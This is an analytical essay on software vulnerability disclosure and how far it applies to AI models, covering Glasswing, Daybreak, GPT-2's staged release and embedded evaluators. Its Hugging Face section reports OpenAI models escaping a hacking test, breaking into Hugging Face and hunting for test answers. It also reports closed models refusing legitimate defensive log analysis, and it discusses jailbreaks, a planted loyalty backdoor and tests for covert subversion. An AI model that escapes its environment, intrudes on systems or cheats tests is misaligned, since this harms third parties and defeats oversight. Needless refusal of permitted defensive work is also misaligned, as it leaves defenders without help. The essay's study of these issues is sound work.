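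Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of them by the end. But progress was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the vulnerabilities eventually reported. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

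These results weaken Rescorla's case, but only for programs whose developers keep looking for flaws. The researchers could not measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports could also mean a fall in interest. Rescorla found no decline, but the data for any one program were sparse, so this is not strong evidence that there was none.

Rescorla also left out the effect of publication on software makers, because there was no good data on whether embarrassment made them write safer software. Better evidence came later on whether publication makes them release fixes sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that once a vulnerability was public, the maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google Project Zero's experience with deadlines fits this result,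 though both comparisons are observational. Faster patching lowers C<sub>pub</sub>, as Rescorla acknowledged, and so makes disclosure more attractive.

### How often people find the same flaw

Rescorla's readers disputed his low estimate of p, the chance that someone else would find the same bug, almost at once. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Two studies in 2017 measured p in different ways.

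In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted how many had been discovered independently more than once. Between 15% and 20% were rediscovered within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days, the length of Google Project Zero's disclosure deadline.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) and checked when the underlying vulnerabilities became public. On average, this happened 6.9 years after the initial discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities that were still secret.

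The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions, as Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* explains. Herr and his colleagues studied the chance that a second party finds a flaw. The RAND researchers studied how long flaws in a stockpile like an intelligence agency's would stay out of public view. Such a stockpile may contain flaws that are unusually hard to find, since its owners have reason to keep those likely to stay secret.

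Neither number measures Rescorla's p directly. The people in Herr's data mostly reported the flaws they found, so they were not the attackers in the formula, and nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. The period also matters, because if the rate stayed at 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about 44% of the flaws in ten years. In the example with $10 million of public attacks, this would favour silence if the secret attacks cost $2.5 million, and would favour disclosure if they cost $40 million.

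The more often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, the stronger the case for governments to keep fewer of them secret for spying, and for software makers to fix them quickly. Herr told CyberScoop that government stockpiles should be smaller or face tougher scrutiny if rediscovery is as common as his team found. Google Project Zero defends its disclosure deadlines partly by arguing that attackers regularly find the same vulnerabilities its own researchers report.

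### Many readers, Heartbleed and xz

The programmer Eric Raymond popularized the idea that with enough people looking at the code, every bug is easy for someone to find. The best-known evidence against it is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that a large share of the world's websites used. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask the server to repeat it. The server didn't check the length, so it filled the rest of its reply with whatever was in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

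The faulty code was public from early 2012, but nobody reported it until 2014, when a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it at about the same time. This rediscovery is a reason not to assume that a flaw is safe because it has gone unnoticed for two years.

Heartbleed shows that permission to read code doesn't mean qualified people read it. According to OpenSSL's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the bug showed that the resources available to maintain open-source software didn't match its importance. Companies responded by giving more money, but OpenSSL fears they are forgetting the lesson.

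The xz backdoor was deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a little-noticed compression program that many versions of Linux include, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 the project released a version with a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. It had not yet reached most stable versions of Linux.

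Supporters and critics of open source both cite this case. Freund found the backdoor because he noticed slow logins, not by reading the code. Anyone reading the code would have had trouble finding it, because the attacker had disguised part of it as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packages for distribution, not in the public repository. But once Freund was suspicious, he could trace the delay to its source without anyone's permission. With a closed program, he would probably have had to report the problem and hope that the company investigated.

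The attacker also relied on a different kind of openness, since a stranger could earn control of the project. A company can publish its source code without accepting outside contributions, and an employee can plant a backdoor in a closed program. Neither case shows how often open or closed programs go wrong. Together they show that public code is useful when somebody has the time, skill and reason to examine it.

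### AI and the strain on disclosure

AI systems now provide much of the time and skill needed to read code carefully. At first, they mostly produced bad reports. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, describes one submission that named a nonexistent function and reported a crash that never happened.

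The reports then improved. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing and OpenAI began similar programmes. By October Stenberg was receiving many good reports. He finds AI excellent at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether they endanger anyone.

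The number of known software flaws has grown quickly. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026, 167 in April (around the time it started using Mythos) and 966 in September. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that an IBM executive expected about 66,000 new entries in public vulnerability catalogues in 2026, four times as many as seven years earlier. It is too early to tell whether the surge will continue or will end as older flaws are found and fixed, because people are also searching much harder than before.

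Someone has to check every report, which Stenberg estimates takes hours to days per report. Proving that a flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a dangerous one. OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Over 12 months it received a little more than 400 vulnerability reports, and only 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue. At one working day each, 70 reports a month would occupy more than three engineers full time, and many open-source projects have no full-time staff.

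Bad reports also remain a problem. Google paused reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software from 1 October 2026 until the end of the year, because most of the automated submissions were invalid. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before contacting anyone, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

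AI is less reliable at repairs. In August 2026 researchers at 1Password's Off-by-1 Labs tested AI-written patches, and TechRadar reports that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Only 26% fixed it without changing how the program behaved or causing another problem. The patches were much better when the AI had enough background information about the program.

Duplicate reports may matter most for disclosure. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that the private Linux security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and finding the same vulnerabilities. If so, the rediscovery rate for flaws that these tools can find is probably well above the 2017 figures, and an attacker with similar tools could find them too. A higher p in Rescorla's formula strengthens the case for reporting a flaw, and it also means that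 keeping the report private for 90 days protects users less.

Publishing a fix can now also lead to attacks sooner. Google Project Zero already treated a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, since attackers study such changes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits, so waiting periods give less protection and projects must release fixes faster.

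Users often don't have the fix when a clue to the flaw becomes public. Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, describes how a chip company may fix its software before the phone makers that use it add the fix to their products. The team announces its reports early partly to shorten this delay. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses a similar gap in open-source projects, where developers fix a flaw in the main code but not in the versions people have installed. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but have become easy to find.

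Attackers' growing speed is therefore a reason to shorten deadlines, but maintainers with 70 reports to check need more time. More money and more engineers would ease this conflict, and at least five industry projects to help open-source maintainers began between May and July 2026. The standard 90-day deadline has so far stayed in place. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, shows that the team still gave Apple 90 days to fix the flaws it reported on 30 October.

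## How far the comparison with software holds

Telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI tried to do something similar with its AI model GPT-2 in 2019, and people have argued since then about whether the comparison with software holds.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs of English on almost any subject, which was new at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February and warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company withheld the full model's 1.5 billion weights, the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and called this partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible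 disclosure" is an older term in computer security for coordinated disclosure.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It published a version with 355 million weights in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research groups studied the larger versions under agreements with the company.

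Two of the groups produced results that bear on OpenAI's final decision to release the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason for the release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and found that it could produce propaganda of each kind.

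*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. They also acknowledge that they could not observe states and other skilled groups, so it is hard to tell from the lack of recorded misuse whether delaying the full model's release worked or was unnecessary.

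The delay also depended on other people not releasing their own versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version, but two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy the model was to replicate. OpenAI had trouble finding out how far other groups had got, because researchers usually keep unpublished work private.

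OpenAI had nothing like a patch for GPT-2. The closest substitute was a detector, a program that tries to tell the model's text from human writing. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, which is too low to be reliable when few of the texts are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 product reviews come from a machine and the detector errs on 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 genuine reviews, so about five in six of its warnings would be false. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. The accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76% after the company fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Publishing a detector also lets forgers test their text against it, whereas a software patch protects everyone who installs it even if attackers study it.

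Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by publishing text samples from all four sizes of the model. Researchers could train detectors on the samples, but the samples couldn't show how the full model would write after fine-tuning. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

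### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed from computer security. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model and took the term "zero-day" from security, where it means a vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, thought OpenAI's delay was too long because software researchers often wait only about a month.

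Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that conclusions about software should not be applied to AI without first showing that they hold there. Publishing knowledge of how to cause harm helps both people who want to cause it and people who want to prevent it, and the balance varies by field. They proposed assessing that balance by comparing how much a publication helps each group.

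How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify publishing something on the grounds that a rival will soon publish it too, but should ask what policy they would want their whole field to follow. This keeps them from judging each release only against the one before.

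Attackers must also notice a published result, understand it and obtain whatever else the attack requires before they can use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to produce it. Who these people are depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea is most useful to strong research teams that had nearly found it themselves, while weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

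The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three more:

- how many additional people will work on a defence because of the publication
- whether an effective defence exists
- how difficult and expensive it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

These tests favor publishing software vulnerabilities. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the vulnerability completely. Automatic updates deliver it to users, and a website's operator can apply it at once. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the vulnerability on their own, so publishing it helps them less.

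In other fields, publication helps defenders less than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with the key to one room in a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method, though publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from. Knowledge about nuclear weapons is of almost no use to defenders, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

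Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often be closer to physical locks than to software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

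Shevlane and Dafoe reached this conclusion by reasoning from examples rather than measuring anything, and they left out the other benefits of open science. Their examples are also dated. In 2020 the obvious misuses were fraud and fake text, but by 2026 hacking had become one of the main worries. AI used for hacking attacks software, which they considered the easiest kind of system to patch. The comparison with software therefore holds better for hacking than they expected, provided that people can write and install the patches fast enough.

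### Flaws in models and capabilities of models

In AI, "disclosure" covers two different acts. One is disclosing a flaw in a model, as a researcher might disclose a bug in a browser. The other is publishing a model's weights, which discloses a capability that people can use against many targets. The table compares both with a vulnerability in ordinary software.

| | Vulnerability in a program | Flaw in a closed model | Flaw in an open-weight model | Dangerous capability of an open-weight model |
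|---|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes known | One defect | One defect | One defect | A skill that works on many targets |
| Is there a discrete fix? | Usually, a change to the code | Sometimes: a new filter or a return to an older version. Retraining may only make the flaw rarer | Retraining, with the same uncertainty. Holders can leave out filters | Not in copies already public. Defenders have to protect the targets |
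| How long does it take? | Often weeks | Days for a filter or an older version, longer for retraining | As long as retraining takes | Weeks for one software bug, years for some vaccines |
| Does it reach existing copies? | Those whose owners update, often automatically | Yes, all users at once | Only if each holder installs it | No |
| Who has to act? | The maker and its users | The developer | The developer and every holder | Software makers, companies, health services |

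The comparison works best for flaws that harm the person running the model. A company whose open-weight model follows malicious instructions hidden in a document has the same reason to install a corrected version as to update its browser. The comparison works badly for jailbreaks, because the person who would have to install the fix benefits from the flaw. A criminal won't install a version that refuses more requests, and with the weights he can remove the refusals anyway.

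The weakness that a model's capability exploits is outside the model, so the balance between attack and defense depends on what defenders can do with the same knowledge. In computer security, if a model finds a bug in a bank's software, an attacker can use it to break in, but the bank can also repair it. The bank can check software with the model before installing it, so in the long run defenders might remove most of the bugs that such a model can find. Until then, attackers can exploit bugs in older software that nobody has checked.

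In biology the same knowledge is much less useful for defence. Vaccine researchers may learn something about a virus from instructions for making it, but someone still has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV, but they accept that publication could make sense where an effective treatment is possible within a reasonable time. Amodei's fear that biology favours attackers is also based on how long a defence takes, though in his July post for Anthropic he leaves the question to be settled by testing.

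In biology, the best time to act is therefore before release, when a developer can still filter the training data. The software practice of shipping a product and repairing it later is the part of the comparison that fits biology worst.

### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation with invented figures can show which of these differences matter most for flaws in models.

Suppose benign finders, who report flaws, discover a particular flaw b times a year on average, and hostile finders, who exploit flaws, discover it h times a year. If discoveries are random and independent, the probability that a hostile finder comes first is h/(b + h), and the average time until anyone first discovers the flaw is 1/(b + h) years. With b = 4 and h = 1, the probability is 20% and the average time is 2.4 months.

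If publishing the weights triples both rates, to 12 and 3, the probability that a hostile finder comes first is still 20% (3/15), but the first discovery now comes after 0.8 months. This resembles Anderson's result for ideal software, in which openness helps both sides equally. Any difference in safety then comes from what happens after the discovery.

Count a copy of the model as exposed from the moment anyone finds the flaw until the copy is free of it. This pessimistically assumes that attackers learn of the flaw as soon as a benign finder reports it. The first report comes after 12/b months on average, and the developer then takes r months to repair the flaw. A repaired copy is therefore exposed, in months, for an average of

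12/b − 12/(b + h) + r

If people use the model for two years, an unrepaired copy is exposed for 24 − 12/(b + h) months. The table assumes a repair takes a quarter of a month, about a week.

| Case | b | h | Chance that a hostile finder comes first | Exposure if every copy gets the repair | Average exposure if half the copies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.85 months | Does not arise |
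| Open weights, both rates triple | 12 | 3 | 20% | 0.45 months | 11.8 months |
| Open weights, mostly benign finders gain | 24 | 1.5 | 6% | 0.28 months | 11.9 months |
| Open weights, mostly hostile finders gain | 6 | 6 | 50% | 1.25 months | 12.1 months |

If holders repair every copy and both rates triple, openness roughly halves the exposure, because a benign finder reports the flaw sooner. Supporters of open-source software have this case in mind. If holders repair only half the copies, the average exposure is about 14 times that of the closed model. They would have to repair about 98% of copies for the open model to do as well as the closed one.

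Repair time also affects how long a model is exposed. If the repair took three months, the closed model would be exposed for 3.6 months and a fully repaired open one for 3.2. Earlier discovery would still shorten the exposure by 0.4 months, but that is a small part of the total.

The two sides in the debate mostly argue about who gains more from openness. The answer matters a good deal if every copy gets the repair. Exposure then lasts 0.28 months if openness mostly attracts benign finders and 1.25 months, longer than for the closed model, if it mostly attracts hostile ones. If half the copies stay unrepaired, it makes almost no difference which kind of finder openness attracts. Adding mostly benign finders even leads to slightly longer exposure than tripling both rates, because their reports expose the unrepaired copies sooner. This is a version of Rescorla's old objection to disclosure.

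The share of repaired copies could be high for some models. Most users of very large open-weight models rent them, so a few hosting companies could repair most of the copies in use. But that share doesn't measure protection against jailbreaks, which depends on the attacker's own copy, and he will not repair it.

The calculation also favors closed models because it assumes that the developer's repair works. A filter that blocks one wording of a harmful request may miss another. If so, every user of the closed service is still exposed, and nobody outside the company can repair the model.

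### A head start for defenders

Some developers now let defenders use a powerful model before the public can. For a capability, this is the closest equivalent to the coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. Coordinated disclosure normally gives a software maker early warning of a single flaw, whereas these programmes give it early use of a tool that finds flaws. Each flaw then goes through the usual process of private report, patch and publication.

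Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

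Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs there lagged. The model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious ones, and they had patched 75, or 14%. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Businesses that used a public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

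The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had addressed both points in the May update he was discussing. It was withholding details until users had installed the patches, to avoid helping attackers, and it cited outside tests, including one by XBOW, in which Mythos did better than existing models. It also said the count was low because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed and some maintainers patch without announcing it.

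More patches followed, but sources disagree on how many. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217, or 0.6%, as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes dated from after the start of September, while the list of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. The percentage is unfairly low if most findings are still unchecked, as they were in May. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own figures as 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629, or about 12%, confirmed as patched. The two counts appear to measure different things, but by either count the great majority of the vulnerabilities remain unpatched.

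VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The head start may be working, but it may also be that most of the vulnerabilities are of little use to attackers, or that attackers have not yet got round to them.

Glasswing therefore supports part of the comparison with software. Defenders with early access find vulnerabilities, and those who control their own code can repair them quickly. But the extra time helps only if someone has the capacity to write the patches. In the illustration's terms, Glasswing greatly raised b, while r stayed high for much open-source software.

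The deadline also works differently. A researcher who reports a software flaw chooses the date of publication and can extend it. Anthropic cannot do either, because its head start ends when somebody else releases a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project that month, bringing the total to about 200, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. By that estimate, it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them, although many of the 200 maintain software that a great many others rely on.

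OpenAI took a broader approach. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams would get models that refuse fewer security requests. In August the company divided the programme, now named Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, the Blue tier suits most defenders and offers general models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. The Red tier adds specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to a later OpenAI model list, the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses fewer requests only for Red users, who need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

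A broader programme protects more organisations but gives more people a chance to leak or abuse their access. Solaiman and colleagues had already noted this trade-off when OpenAI was choosing partners for GPT-2. They had to negotiate each agreement separately, and suggested that it would scale better to vet people once and then give them access to several models, which is close to what Daybreak does.

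Giving defenders early access to a model helps them only while the model stays closed, because once the weights are published anyone can download them. The developer can still release the weights later. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and an open-weight developer could give defenders several months rather than a brief test. But the longer the developer waits, the more likely a competitor is to publish first.

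### Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, could not get closed models to help after it discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's computers, then stolen passwords and access keys and moved from one group of machines to another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company investigated.

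Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. They first sent the log to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The staff switched to the open-weight GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own machines. By the company's account, the analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

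The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the usual filters. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

People with a stake in the dispute drew broad lessons from the episode. David Sacks wrote that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open models are the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business is built on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its report, writing that the episode was not an argument against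 safety measures on hosted models.

The episode does support Delangue on one point. Safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defenders when they most need help, and an open-weight model lets them carry on without anyone's permission. Hugging Face was not the only defender with this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. GLM 5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the job did not require the most capable model available.

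This episode is weak evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because it is a single case and Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open models. Nobody measured how the investigation would have gone with a closed model that complied with requests. The episode is also not evidence that open weights help attackers, because the attacking models were closed, and their owner had switched off their safeguards.

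Vetted access might have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack, but OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme only afterwards. Using a hosted model would still have meant sending stolen credentials to another company during the break-in, so vetted access would not have replaced everything GLM 5.2 provided.

The repairs after the attack fit the distinction between software flaws and model capabilities. Hugging Face closed the holes in its own code. The agents had also exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI used to install software packages. JFrog fixed the vulnerability after OpenAI reported it. No patch could remove the models' hacking ability. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model, an unreleased prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it, which it could do only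 because nobody else had the weights.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. A large company can afford this, but many smaller organisations would have to arrange in advance to rent computing power or rely on a vetted service.

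## Finding flaws without full release

A developer can let outsiders examine a model closely while keeping the weights on its own machines. Toby Shevlane called this "structured access" in a 2022 paper. People use the model through an interface that limits what they can do with it, and nobody gets a copy to change or pass on. The AuditBench experiments suggest that a flexible enough interface can preserve much of the benefit of openness. However, the developer decides who gets access and often has a say in what they publish.

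| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they can see | Who chooses them | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Any customer | Answers to their own requests | Nobody, but the company can ban them | The customer, at the risk of a ban or a lawsuit |
| Researcher programme | Successful applicants | The model, sometimes with free use or deeper access | The developer | The researcher, within the programme's terms |
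| Bug bounty | Anyone who registers, or invited testers | Usually what customers see | The developer, which also decides which flaws count | The finder, when the programme's rules allow it |
| Government testing institute | The institute's staff | New models before and after release | The government picks the staff, and the developer agrees to take part | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
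| Embedded evaluators | Named staff of an outside organisation | Selected internal systems, training data and unreleased models | The developer | The evaluator, after the developer has asked for redactions |

Researcher access programmes reach few people. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe applicants who never heard back and a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. They base this on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledge that their sample leaves out people whom the obstacles deterred entirely.

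Government institutes have more standing but, in the US and the UK, have relied on the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. AI companies had made a similar pledge to the British institute in 2023. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had honoured it by June 2024, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before launch. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without such an agreement because it could download them.

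### What came of the September pledge

Before 2026, an outside evaluator typically got a few days with a nearly finished model. Some evaluators also began to review the developer's safety case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore check Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic had chosen which one to make.

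In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and look into problems that never appear in a finished product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 29 September both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

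Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

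Anthropic later gave METR a place as well. Six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish an analysis that may cover risk levels, incidents and working practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories the two defined in advance. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, which differ in how much they see and whether they need permission to publish. Among other conditions, evaluators must be independent, for example by owning no shares in Anthropic and taking no funding from it, which Accenture would seem not to satisfy.

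OpenAI's programme began badly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would weaken any evaluation that relies on staff to volunteer what they know, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

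On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.
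- **METR** will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions).
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how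 the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, a copy of an NPR report), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded in the same report that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that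 it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and waiting periods before publication.

The assessors will still see things that nobody can learn from downloaded weights. For example, the loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger planted in a model was easier to find in the training data than by querying the model. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, while OpenAI's assessors can examine some of the company's data and study how a model behaved internally before release. Embedded access is potentially better than open weights for finding flaws that originate in training, but worse for finding flaws that the developer has not thought to put on the agenda, since each organisation has a narrow task.

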